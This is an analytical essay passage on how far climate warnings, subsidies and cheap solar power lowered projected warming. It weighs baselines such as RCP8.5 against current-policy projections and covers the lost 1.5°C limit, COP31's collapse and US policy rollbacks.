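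The case against crediting climate warnings is that much of the technology was developed for other reasons. Bell Labs made its solar cell 25 years before the Charney report, and both the American and the Japanese research programmes were responses to expensive oil. The chip industry supplied silicon and the techniques for cutting it. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that up to 23% of the fall in panel costs came from outside the solar industry. Danish companies developed modern wind turbines after the 1973 oil shock. Exxon chemists built an early rechargeable lithium battery in the same decade, also because of concerns about oil, and Sony first sold lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for video cameras. The climate was at most one of China's reasons for backing solar power. Even the German coalition that passed the solar law had other reasons, since the Green party wanted to replace nuclear power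 and its partners wanted jobs.

A rough calculation suggests that subsidies may have put solar power about twelve years ahead of where it would otherwise be. If the world's solar capacity had grown by 20% a year after 2000, about its pace in the 1990s, it would have risen from a little over 1 GW to about 115 GW by 2025. The world actually passed that total around 2013. The estimate assumes that costs depend on cumulative production. It somewhat understates the effect of subsidies, because Japan was already paying them in the 1990s. It also overstates the effect of the warnings, because many later subsidies, especially China's, had other purposes.

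The warnings probably brought cheap solar power forward by several years, mainly by creating the German market at a time when nobody would have paid for one for any other reason. Those years matter a lot because warming depends on cumulative emissions. But the warnings did not produce the technology, and solar power would probably have become cheap eventually without them. They deserve less credit for wind and even less for batteries, which demand for phones and laptops had already made much cheaper before many people bought electric cars.

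The same history also provides one of the better arguments that the response failed. Nemet points out that solar power took six decades to become cheap and asks why it took so long. By 1980 the world had made perhaps 10 to 20 megawatts of panels. If the price started at $29 per watt and fell 20% each time that total doubled, buying enough panels for ten doublings would have cost roughly $50 billion to $105 billion in 2015 dollars. It would have brought the price down to about $3 per watt, which the industry did not reach until after 2001. Money alone might not have achieved this, because much of the progress depended on laboratory research and on techniques that chip makers had yet to develop. But governments could have tried it for much less than they were prepared to spend on making fuel from coal. President Carter's synthetic fuel plan was priced at $88 billion in 1979, or nearly $290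 billion in 2015 dollars.

### Why a cheap substitute makes cooperation easier

Climate treaties struggled because each country pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose solar electricity costs $27 more per megawatt hour than coal electricity, and coal power emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt hour. Switching then costs $30 per tonne avoided. If a tonne does $100 of damage worldwide and a country suffers 5% of it, that country spends $30 to save itself $5. No country gains by switching alone, even though all of them would gain if they all switched.

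If solar electricity then becomes $9 cheaper than coal, switching saves the country $10 per tonne before counting any climate benefit. The country now has a reason to switch without a treaty, trust in its rivals or even a belief in climate change. Companies and states gain by adopting the safe technology, whereas in the slow-takeoff argument each gains by pressing ahead with a dangerous one.

Recent events fit this account. Nemet told Inside Climate News that poorer countries are now adopting solar power faster than rich ones. According to UNEP's *New report highlights five reasons for hope in the climate fight* (2026), electric vehicles made up over a quarter of new car sales worldwide in 2025 and 60% in Ethiopia, which has banned imports of petrol cars largely to save money on foreign fuel. When the Strait of Hormuz closed in early 2026, countries with more wind and solar power had less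 fuel to buy at crisis prices. Dardour and colleagues estimate that renewables saved Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines $5.7 billion on coal and gas in 2025.

German electricity customers took on well over €100 billion in costs to support early, expensive solar panels, and most of the benefit went to other countries. Developing a cheap substitute is therefore still a collective-action problem, but a smaller one that comes at an earlier stage. A few willing countries can pay to make a technology cheap, whereas a treaty to cut emissions needs nearly all the large emitters to take part.

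National interest can also work against adoption, because so much of the industry is in China that other governments worry about depending on one supplier. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports average battery pack prices of $145 per kilowatt hour in North America and $88 in China, and attributes the difference partly to tariffs and the expense of building separate supply chains.

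### When new supply adds to the old

Cheap clean energy reduces emissions only if people burn less fossil fuel as a result. IRENA estimates that renewables avoided 8.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, but such figures are calculated as if renewable electricity replaced fossil generation. Some renewable electricity meets demand that would not have existed if electricity had been more expensive.

The solar and wind capacity added in 2025 can generate about 1,200 terawatt hours a year, or nearly 4% of the world's electricity, at the average output that Dardour and colleagues give for new plants. Fossil plants can run less if demand for electricity grows by less than that in a year, but if it grows by more, they have to run more, even after a record year for building clean power, unless nuclear or hydroelectric output makes up the difference.

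Old power stations are harder to displace than cost comparisons suggest, because these usually set a new solar plant against a new coal or gas plant. The owner of an existing coal plant has already paid to build it and will keep running it as long as the electricity sells for more than the cost of fuel and upkeep. If some countries burn less coal and oil, prices fall, which encourages others to burn more. Carbon prices and closure dates deal with both problems, but they again require governments to accept a cost.

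Solar plants also produce most of their electricity at the same hours, so each new one earns less at midday and adds no supply in the evening. Batteries are easing both problems. About a quarter of the large solar capacity that opened in 2025 came with storage, and at the best sites such plants can supply power 95% of the time for under $85 per megawatt hour. That is competitive with new gas plants in Germany or Japan, where gas is expensive, but not in places where gas plants can generate for $50 to $60.

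In poorer countries, the main obstacle to solar power is often high interest rates. Most of a solar plant's cost, almost all of it, comes at the start, while a gas plant spreads much of its cost over years of buying fuel, so expensive loans hurt solar more. Dardour and colleagues find that national conditions such as inflation and political risk explain 56% of the variation in financing costs, while the choice of technology explains 24%. Most of the growth in energy demand will come from countries where borrowing is expensive, and cheaper panels do little to lower interest rates there.

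## Projected warming falls from about 4°C to under 3°C

Cheap clean energy and a plateau in coal use have lowered most estimates of warming by 2100. In the late 2000s, many researchers expected about 4°C above the pre-industrial level. Most current-policy projections are now between 2.5°C and 3°C. This drop is a difference between two forecasts. Defenders of the partial-success reading can count it as avoided warming, but part of it may come from a change of method or from an early forecast that was too high.

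### From laws to a temperature

Analysts make a current-policy projection in three steps, starting with an estimate of how each country's existing policies will affect its emissions over the next decade or so. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025), from Climate Action Tracker, a research project that has followed climate policy since 2009, covers 40 governments.

The analysts then extend the emissions to 2100, assuming that policy does not change while technology costs continue their trends. This is the weakest step, because nobody knows what energy will cost in 2070. Hausfather, in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*, calls defining current policy "decidedly challenging" for this reason.

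The last step is to run the emissions through a climate model. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) uses 841 versions of a simple model, which all reproduce past warming but differ in how strongly the climate responds to CO2. Their median warming for a doubling of CO2 is 3°C, the same as the Charney panel's estimate in 1979. Each set of emissions therefore produces a range of temperatures, and the analyst has to choose which point in the range to report.

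UNEP reports the temperature that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker reports the median, which warming has a 50% chance of staying below. UNEP's figure is therefore higher even when the two groups expect the same warming. In 2025 UNEP's headline figure was 2.8°C and the Tracker's was 2.6°C, but The Climate Brink's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025) gives UNEP's central estimate as 2.6°C too.

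The 2026 figures fit the same pattern. According to Jendrischik's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026), UNEP's projection leaves a one-in-three chance of more than 2.8°C and a one-in-ten chance of more than 3.4°C. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, its median is about 2.5°C. UNEP's agreement with Climate Action Tracker is not independent confirmation, because UNEP's latest report uses the Tracker's data from the year before, according to the Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

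### The projections since 2015

The table below takes UNEP's 2022 figure from the NZ Herald, the 2023 figure from UNEP-CCC's *Emissions Gap Report*, and the 2024 and 2025 figures from the abstract of *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 figure comes from the climate scientist Rogelj (2026), who contributed to UNEP's report.

| Year | Climate Action Tracker (median) | UNEP (66% chance of staying below) |
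|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.6°C | – |
| 2021 | 2.7°C | – |
| 2022 | 2.7°C | 2.8°C |
| 2023 | 2.7°C | 3.0°C |
| 2024 | 2.7°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.8°C |

Other estimates from around the time of the Paris Agreement were close to the Tracker's. Yarrow-Soden, in *The climate action emissions evidence*, gives UNEP's range as 3–3.5°C, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected 3.5°C.

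The IEA's 2025 outlook projects 2.5°C of warming in a scenario that includes governments' planned policies if they are backed by detailed targets or rules, and 2.9°C in a scenario that includes only existing law. The agency dropped the existing-law scenario after 2020, saying such a future was hard to imagine. The Climate Brink explains that the agency brought it back under pressure from the United States, which supplies 14% of the agency's budget. The 0.4°C gap between the two projections comes purely from how the agency defines current policy, and it is two-fifths as large as the Tracker's whole improvement between 2015 and 2025.

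Nearly all of the fall in the Tracker's series came before 2021. The projection dropped by 0.9°C between 2015 and 2021, and in November 2026 it was back at its 2021 level. The Tracker's analysts conclude that progress flattened after about 2020. UNEP's central estimate has also hardly moved since 2021. Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on the 2021 report, gave it as about 2.6°C, the same as in 2025.

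The small changes since 2021 mostly reflect how the projections were made. The Tracker's unrounded figure fell from 2.69°C in 2024 to 2.64°C in 2025, mainly because the analysts extended their projection for China to 2100, which better captured the decline they expect there. The rise back to 2.7°C came mostly from updated historical data and refined policy projections. Revised methods account for 0.1°C of UNEP's one-year drop from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, and the rest only returned the projection to about its 2022 level. A change of a tenth of a degree from one year to the next is therefore almost no evidence of what governments did.

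Part of the larger fall before 2021 may also come from changes in method, and Climate Action Tracker warns against attributing all of it to real action. Changes in method probably don't explain most of the fall, because the IEA's projections, which come from a different model, have also fallen by 0.6°C to 1.0°C since before the Paris Agreement.

During the stall, the Tracker's analysts have projected a faster decline after emissions peak in each new edition, because clean technology keeps improving. But they also start from a higher level, because recent emissions have exceeded their earlier projections, and the two changes cancel out. The stall still reflects poorly on governments, because a projection that assumes no new policies should fall whenever governments add policies that work. Five years without a lasting fall suggest either that the new policies achieved little in total or that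 weaker policies elsewhere and rising energy demand offset them.

Current-policy projections exclude promises, so they will be too high if governments keep their word. The Tracker's 2026 projection falls from 2.7°C to 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and to 2.1°C if they also meet their binding long-term targets. It falls to 1.9°C if they do everything they have announced. Most of the extra reduction therefore depends on promises for mid-century, when few of today's leaders will still be in office.

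### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Many of the warnings of 4°C or 5°C that people remember from the 2010s came from a single scenario, *RCP8.5*. It was the highest in a set of emissions scenarios that researchers published in 2011 and named after the extra heating each would cause in 2100. RCP8.5 leads to 8.5 watts per square metre, which by the Charney panel's estimate is slightly more than the effect of doubling CO2 twice. In this scenario, annual CO2 emissions triple over the century, coal use grows fivefold, and people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs out.

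The researchers chose RCP8.5 to represent roughly the 90th percentile of emissions among the baseline scenarios then available. They considered RCP6.0, a scenario with much lower emissions, about equally likely in a world without climate policy. The median baseline led to about 4°C of warming, and RCP8.5 to about 4.5°C.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication for many people treating RCP8.5 as the course the world would follow without new policies. The energy modellers who built the scenarios knew it was an extreme case. The mistake was easy to make in 2011, when emissions had grown by 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive and hardly anyone drove an electric car. Climate scientists also had a practical reason to use an extreme scenario, because a large change in climate is easier to distinguish from natural variation.

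Official reports then repeated the mistake. The US government's 2018 national climate assessment said that emissions growth over the previous 15 to 20 years had been consistent with higher scenarios such as RCP8.5. It compared RCP8.5, with about 4.3°C of warming, to RCP4.5, with about 2.8°C, and presented the difference as the benefit of cutting emissions. *When Less Warming Means More Fear* (2025), an article by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. in The Honest Broker, counts about 17,000 papers from 2010 to 2021 that contrasted the same two scenarios. The count comes from a search engine, so it shows how common the comparison was but not how many of the papers treated RCP8.5 as a forecast.

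Criticism of RCP8.5 grew from 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. In 2019 Ritchie and Hausfather argued that "business as usual" meant about 3°C of warming, and Hausfather and Peters made a similar case in the journal *Nature* the next year. By 2022 the IPCC was saying that RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, did not represent typical business as usual, although it did not rule them out.

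### The 2026 scenarios

Every six or seven years, climate modelling groups run a shared set of scenarios for the IPCC. The latest set, released in September 2026, contains nothing like RCP8.5. Its high scenario assumes that the world rolls back its climate policies, and its medium scenario assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025. Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same climate model, so the results are comparable.

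| Scenario | CO2 emissions in 2100 | Total CO2, 2024–2100 | Median warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (the old highest) | 126 billion tonnes | 7,600 billion tonnes | 4.7°C |
| New high | 55 billion tonnes | 3,820 billion tonnes | 3.3°C |
| New medium | 34 billion tonnes | 2,814 billion tonnes | 2.9°C |

The highest scenarios in the three previous sets all led to warming of 4.6°C to 4.9°C, so this was the first time the top of the range had clearly come down. The bottom of the range rose slightly because emissions had not fallen after 2020, as the old low scenarios assumed they would.

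In the medium scenario, warming stays under 3°C even though the world emits only about a fifth less CO2 in 2100 than it did in 2026. By a rough calculation using the IPCC's best estimate of warming per tonne of CO2, the scenario's emissions add about 1.27°C to the 1.37°C that people had already caused by 2025. Other greenhouse gases and the loss of cooling aerosols presumably explain most of the remaining quarter of a degree.

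In May 2026, after the plan to retire RCP8.5 became public, President Donald Trump posted that a UN committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The designers of the new scenarios instead wrote that the old high emissions had *become* implausible, citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Nobody could have been sure of any of these in 2011. But this explanation doesn't settle how likely RCP8.5 was then, which affects how much of the fall in projected warming counts as progress.

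The new set also makes progress harder to measure because it has no baseline scenarios. Its designers decided not to model a world without climate policy. To measure how much policy and technology have changed the outlook, readers must take the starting point from older scenarios and the end point from the new ones.

### How much of the gap is progress?

In May 2026 Hausfather and colleagues calculated the warming by 2100 under the baseline scenarios in the database behind the IPCC's 2022 assessment. The average was about 3.5°C, compared with 2.8°C for a provisional version of the new medium scenario.

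- From RCP8.5 to the medium scenario, the gap is about 1.7°C.
- From the average baseline to the medium scenario, it is about 0.7°C.

On this estimate, progress in policy and technology accounts for about two-fifths of the apparent improvement. The other 1.0°C comes from treating a worst case as the expected path. The three scientists stress that nobody can know the true baseline, and they offer 3.5°C only as a more justifiable choice than RCP8.5. In support, they cite projections published before the Paris Agreement by the IEA (3.5°C) and Climate Action Tracker (3.6°C).

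The 0.7°C estimate may be too low. The Tracker's 2015 figure already included the effect of policies in force by then, such as the EU carbon market and Germany's solar subsidies, so a comparison that starts in 2015 leaves out anything governments did in the 25 years after the first IPCC report. The database has a similar problem, because solar power was already getting cheaper when modellers ran its scenarios. Hausfather and colleagues accept that this probably makes their baseline slightly too low. Starting from the 4°C median of 2011 would raise the estimate of progress to 1.2°C.

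Other considerations point the opposite way. The final version of the medium scenario gives 2.9°C, which would reduce the difference from 0.7°C to 0.6°C. An average of published scenarios also depends on which assumptions modelling teams chose to run, so it is not an average of likely futures. Way's group showed that the energy models behind such scenarios had badly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. If much of that fall would have happened without climate policy, the models' baselines were too high for reasons unrelated to the response to the warnings.

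The new high scenario, in which governments repeal their recent policies and clean technology improves more slowly, leads to 3.3°C of warming, 0.4°C more than the medium scenario. The difference measures how much progress could still be lost. It probably understates past progress, because a repeal today would not make solar panels expensive again.

### The case that the world was never heading there

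Ted Nordhaus, a founder of the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, rejects the idea that climate policy saved the world from 5°C of warming. In an essay for the Breakthrough Journal (2025), he admits he believed the 5°C projection in 2007, but argues that it was no more plausible then than it is now. The scenarios behind it combined very high population growth, very high economic growth and slow technological change. But birth rates were falling, economic growth was slowing, and economies had been using less carbon per dollar for decades.

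Nordhaus adds that the three assumptions contradict one another. People have fewer children as they become richer, so rapid economic growth is hard to combine with rapid population growth. New technology is the main source of long-term growth, so an economy with slow innovation should not grow quickly. For these reasons the essay calls it "revisionist" to credit climate and energy policy with the lower projections.

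This is a good argument against a 5°C baseline. Hausfather and colleagues agree that RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome, and Nordhaus credits Hausfather and Peters, along with Pielke and Ritchie, with showing this. But the 0.7°C estimate starts from 3.5°C, a mid-range baseline that does not require extreme population growth or stagnant technology. To show that almost none of the improvement was real, Nordhaus would have to argue that the world was already heading for about 3°C in 2015, when the IEA and Climate Action Tracker were projecting half a degree more.

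In 2008 Pielke himself, with Tom Wigley and Christopher Green, criticised baseline scenarios for assuming that economies would decarbonise substantially without any climate policy. Hausfather recalls that they called such assumptions "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst". Informed critics at the time therefore worried that the baselines were too low. They may have been wrong, but their concern makes the later course of emissions look less inevitable than it does in hindsight.

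The two sides also disagree about technology. Nordhaus treats the declining use of carbon as a long-term trend that would have continued anyway. Hausfather and colleagues answer that technology is "not exogenous", meaning its progress depends partly on what governments do. If subsidies helped make solar power cheap, and cheap solar is one reason nobody now expects a century of coal, then policy caused some of what looks like a natural trend.

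The reply is correct but limited, because the subsidies probably only brought cheap solar power forward by several years. Part of the 0.7°C reduction would therefore have happened without climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues grant that projections would probably have fallen even without the Paris Agreement. Their 0.7°C combines the effects of policy and technology, so it does not measure the effect of policy alone, much less that of the scientific warnings.

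Pielke also complains that campaigners keep lowering the threshold for catastrophe. The 2018 US assessment treated warming of less than 3°C as a successful outcome that would cost the country about 1% of its economic output by the end of the century. Now that the world is roughly on that path, he objects in The Honest Broker, UN officials and scientists describe the same temperatures as a disaster. Pielke is right that a standard that tightens whenever the outlook improves can never be met. But part of the shift is justified because the IPCC now expects more harm at any given temperature than it used to. And 2.8°C was never the governments' goal, since they had agreed on "well below 2°C" three years before the US assessment came out.

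### Scoring the improvement

Sprinz's formula can show how much depends on the baseline, with temperatures in place of emissions and the official goal in place of the best achievable policy. If *N* is now the baseline warming, *A* the current-policy projection and *G* the goal, the share of the distance to the goal that the world has covered is

(*N* − *A*) / (*N* − *G*).

From a baseline of 3.5°C, meeting a 2°C goal requires a reduction of 1.5°C. A fall to 2.8°C achieves 0.7°C of that, or 47%. The table repeats the calculation for other baselines, keeping the projection at 2.8°C.

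| Baseline | Share of the way to 2°C | Share of the way to 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C (RCP8.5) | 68% | 57% |
| 4.0°C (median baseline in 2011) | 60% | 48% |
| 3.5°C (Hausfather and colleagues) | 47% | 35% |
| 3.0°C (a sceptic's baseline) | 20% | 13% |

People who disagree about whether the world is two-thirds or one-fifth of the way to 2°C may therefore agree about the present outlook, because the projection in every row is 0.8°C above the 2°C goal. The lowest scores change the most, proportionally, when the projection changes slightly. Replacing 2.8°C with the final medium scenario's 2.9°C lowers the score for a 3.5°C baseline from 47% to 40%, but lowers the score for a 3.0°C baseline from 20% to 10%.

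A baseline of about 3.5°C has the best support because independent estimates from before the Paris Agreement cluster around it. Even so, the 47% score overstates how much progress governments have made by responding to warnings, since it counts every improvement regardless of cause.

The score also counts emissions cuts that have not happened yet. Even at the top of Hoppe and colleagues' range, ten years of avoided emissions would have added only about 0.03°C of warming. Almost all of the 0.7°C therefore depends on future cuts, which will happen only if governments keep their policies and companies keep building clean energy for decades.

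In another respect the score may be too harsh, because it treats each tenth of a degree as equally harmful. Some economic models assume that damage grows with the square of warming. On that assumption, a fall from 3.5°C to 2.8°C avoids 53% of the damage that a fall to 2°C would avoid.

### The range around 2.9°C and the years after 2100

Under current policies, warming still has a substantial chance of exceeding 3°C, even though the central estimate is lower. In the medium scenario, Hausfather finds a 5–95% range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C in 2100, with about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C. The range reflects uncertainty about how sensitive the climate is and how much CO2 the land and oceans will keep absorbing. Most central estimates are now 3°C or less, but Nordhaus writes that this is true of estimates of the *worst case*.

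The top of the range for current policies, 3.9°C, is higher than the old baseline's central estimate of 3.5°C, but a more sensitive climate would also have made the baseline hotter. If warming scales in the same proportion in both cases, a climate that warms by 3.9°C under current policies would have warmed by about 4.7°C under the baseline. The avoided warming would then be 0.8°C instead of 0.6°C, though the outcome would be much more dangerous.

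Emissions could also turn out higher or lower than in the medium scenario, which its designers warn against treating as the most likely future. Climate policy has strengthened over the past two decades, and Hausfather thinks it is much more likely to keep strengthening than to stay as it is. Many experts are less hopeful. In a survey Hausfather cites, 58% of IPCC authors thought there was at least an even chance of reaching 3°C by 2100.

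The "under 3°C" figure also depends on ending the projection in 2100. Emissions in the medium scenario are still far from zero by then, so warming continues. It passes 2°C in about 2050 and 3°C in about 2110. The chance of exceeding 4°C grows to one in four by 2150, and eventually to about one in two if emissions continue. In the high scenario, the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 is about 60%.

Hausfather and colleagues put warming in 2150 at about 3.7°C in the provisional version of the medium scenario. So if governments froze their policies today, the world would still reach 3.5°C, the old baseline's projection for 2100, before 2150.

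## Since 2021: near-flat emissions, policy rollbacks and the loss of the 1.5°C limit

Projections of warming by 2100 have barely changed since about 2021, and emissions have been close to flat. The Global Carbon Project expects the world to emit 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. Much of the drop comes from oil emissions, which fell by 1.9% after the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up prices. Coal emissions rose by 0.6%.

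Total CO2 emissions, which include those from clearing and burning land, still reached a record 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains that the whole increase came from land emissions. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, dried out South-East Asia and worsened its peat fires. If land emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have fallen to about 42.6 billion tonnes.

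In 2025 emissions from land fell instead. UNEP's *The point of return* puts that year's greenhouse gas emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, 0.1 billion less than in 2024. Fossil CO2 rose, but CO2 from land use fell by about 0.5 billion tonnes, partly because of fewer wildfires. So neither year's total is a good guide to how well climate policy is working. According to the summary that Desdemona Despair reprints, UNEP considers it too soon to conclude that emissions have levelled off. Its figure for 2025 could be wrong by 5.5 billion tonnes in either direction.

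### Why one dip does not establish a peak

The Global Carbon Project's estimate of the change in fossil CO2 emissions in 2026 ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. If the errors follow a bell curve and that range covers between 68% and 95% of possible outcomes, the chance that emissions rose is roughly one in five to one in three.

Even a confirmed fall in emissions in 2026 would be weak evidence that they have peaked. Fossil emissions fell in 2009 and 2020 and then climbed to new records. They hardly grew between 2014 and 2016, and some people announced a peak, but growth resumed in 2017. Much of the 2026 dip is due to high oil prices, and drivers and airlines will probably burn more oil when the price falls.

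The share of growth in energy demand that clean technology can cover is a better sign of where emissions are heading. Researchers in the project calculate that new solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising demand would otherwise add. To offset all of them, the world would have to add clean technology 50% faster. If yearly additions grew by 15% a year and demand kept growing at its present pace, that would take about three years. Corinne Le Quéré, who led the analysis, also thinks a further acceleration could turn global emissions around "within a few years". But the outcome depends heavily on China, where half of the avoided emissions are.

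The longer trend is stronger evidence than any single year. The Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025) reports that fossil CO2 emissions grew by about 3% a year in the 2000s but by 0.8% a year over the last decade, and attributes the slowdown partly to climate policy. Growth in total greenhouse gas emissions slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016. If these emissions had kept growing at the old rate after 2016, they would have been nearly 5 billion tonnes higher in 2025. That figure happens to fall in the middle of Hoppe's estimate of the emissions policy was preventing by 2020. But China's slower economic growth would have reduced emissions growth even without climate policy.

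Emissions growth has slowed most in the electricity sector. Argus Media reports that in EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, power was the only sector whose greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, by 0.3%. Deng and colleagues estimate that the sector's CO2 emissions fell by 0.9%. Governments have had the most policies for electricity, and its clean substitutes are the cheapest, so the partial-success reading predicts that emissions would fall there first. But a fall of less than 1% in the easiest sector, 47 years after the Charney report, is also what one would expect if the failure reading were right about the pace.

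### What it means to exceed 1.5°C

On 2 September 2026 UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*, the first report by a UN agency to treat the 1.5°C limit as out of reach. The limit refers to average warming over a couple of decades, so 2024 did not break it, even though that year was more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average, partly because of an El Niño. Human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025, and if it keeps rising by 0.27°C a decade, it will pass 1.5°C in about 2030.

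Anderson (2026), in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*, reports UNEP's estimate that the world could emit only 130 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2026 onward and stay below the 1.5°C limit. To do that, emissions would have to fall in a straight line from their 2025 level to zero in 2031, since six years at an average of half the present 43 billion tonnes a year comes to 129 billion.

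The 1.5°C limit can now be met only through *overshoot*, a period in which warming exceeds the limit before coming back below it. Older scenarios for 1.5°C allowed an overshoot of less than 0.1°C. On the best path that UNEP still considers available, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

Bringing temperatures back down requires removing CO2 from the air, since reaching zero emissions only stops the warming. UNEP's path needs about 320 billion tonnes of removal this century, or some 4.3 billion tonnes a year if spread evenly to 2100. New forests now take up roughly 1.9 billion tonnes a year, about half of what permanent deforestation releases. Newer methods, such as filtering CO2 from the air and storing it underground, remove about 2 million tonnes a year, equal to less than thirty minutes of the world's fossil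 emissions. UNEP calls the ability to remove so much CO2 uncertain, which seems too optimistic. Anderson reports that reversing a decade of warming at today's rate could take fifty years, even on optimistic assumptions.

### Harms that a return would not undo

Some of the damage should fade if the temperature falls. Heatwaves depend closely on the current temperature, for example, so they should become less severe again. Other damage is permanent on any timescale that matters to people now alive:

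- Sea level would keep rising for centuries, because deep water and large ice sheets respond slowly to heat.
- Extinct species would not return. More than 80% of tropical coral reefs bleached between 2023 and 2025, and UNEP gives warm-water corals little chance of surviving the century in any scenario.
- Permafrost that thaws releases CO2 and methane, which people cannot simply put back.
- Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already have passed the point where further loss is unstoppable. MacDonald and colleagues had warned in 1979 that this ice sheet might disintegrate.

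*Limiting Overshoot* (2026), a press release from one UNEP author's university, Newcastle, adds that some communities may have to move even if temperatures later fall. The chance of irreversible change depends on how hot the world gets and how long it stays hot. Each further tenth of a degree is still worth avoiding after the limit is missed, because there is no sudden threshold at 1.5°C. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) warns that readers may miss this, because UNEP describes the problem at length but says little about phasing out fossil fuels.

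### Does losing the limit settle the matter?

Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, presented the finding by saying "we have climate procrastinated". The earlier comparison with the Toronto conference's target supports her. If the world had cut fossil emissions by 1.3% a year from 1990, warming would now be around 1.2°C, and annual emissions including those from land would be about 19 billion tonnes. At the IPCC's best estimate of warming per tonne, people could then have kept emitting at that rate for more than thirty years before reaching 1.5°C. At the current rate, they have less than four years left. Scientists and officials publicly recommended such cuts in 1988, so the loss of the limit is a direct result of not following their advice.

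Governments adopted the 1.5°C limit only in 2015, when warming had already reached about 1.1°C, and largely because small island states pressed for it. A defender of the partial-success reading can therefore argue that the limit is an unfair standard, and this is a good reason not to treat the whole response as a total failure. But the limit's late adoption does not reduce the irreversible losses, since coral reefs die at the same temperature regardless of government commitments.

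### Pledges against the cuts needed

UNEP compares governments' pledges with two paths, one that keeps warming below 2°C and one that overshoots 1.5°C by as little as is still possible. All figures are cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from the 2025 level.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges, if governments keep all of them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Path to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

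Under the pledges, annual emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the lowest-overshoot path and 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path, even if rich countries provide the money that some pledges depend on. About a third of countries have not submitted a new pledge.

The pledges amount to cuts of 1.2–1.6% a year over the decade for all greenhouse gases together, roughly the pace that the Toronto conference recommended for CO2 in 1988. Cuts at that pace would have been a gradual way to meet a temperature goal if they had begun then, but they are far too slow now.

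The 16-billion-tonne gap would be 25 billion tonnes if measured against UNEP's previous scenario for 1.5°C, which assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020. UNEP was right to drop a path that had become impossible, but doing so reduced the gap by more than a third. Pielke complains that campaigners tighten the definition of success when the outlook improves, whereas here UNEP loosened it because governments had failed to make the cuts. Even the looser standard requires emissions to fall by 5.7% a year, faster than the 5.0% a year that the old one required from 2019.

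### COP31 ends without a deal

Governments had a chance to respond at COP31, the annual conference under the 1992 convention, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. It closed on 22 November, two days late, and was the first of these conferences since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overall agreement.

The COP31 talks in Antalya broke down over fossil fuels. Governments had agreed for the first time to move away from them at COP28 in 2023, but the Antalya draft left this out. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and more than 130 countries refused to adopt a text that didn't mention them. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). They say it threatened to walk out although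 many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on climate finance. Neither publisher is neutral, since one belongs to an EU institution and the other, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries. But both accounts attribute the collapse to the dispute over the wording on fossil fuels.

Stoddard's group had blamed the convention's consensus rule for giving a few oil exporters great leverage, and the Antalya talks are a clear example. Countries also discussed how the convention makes decisions but could not reach consensus on that either, so they postponed the discussion until next year.

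The conference did produce smaller results. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that the presidency counted 36 agreed items, many of them procedural. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge outside the formal talks that electricity should supply 35% of the energy people use by 2035. The pledge does not require the electricity to be clean.

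COP31 is a setback for those who expect treaties to cut emissions, but it probably changes emissions very little, because the rejected text would not have forced any country to burn less fuel. After the Copenhagen talks collapsed, the cost of solar electricity fell by 89% in fifteen years and governments passed more than a thousand climate laws and policies.

### Governments that reversed course

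Rollbacks of national policy are a more direct threat, and the largest came in the United States. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, the country's biggest climate law, subsidised clean energy and electric cars, but Congress ended or shortened most of those subsidies in July 2025. President Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle emission limits based on it. UNEP calculated in *Emissions Gap Report 2025* that the US withdrawal from Paris would by itself cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming.

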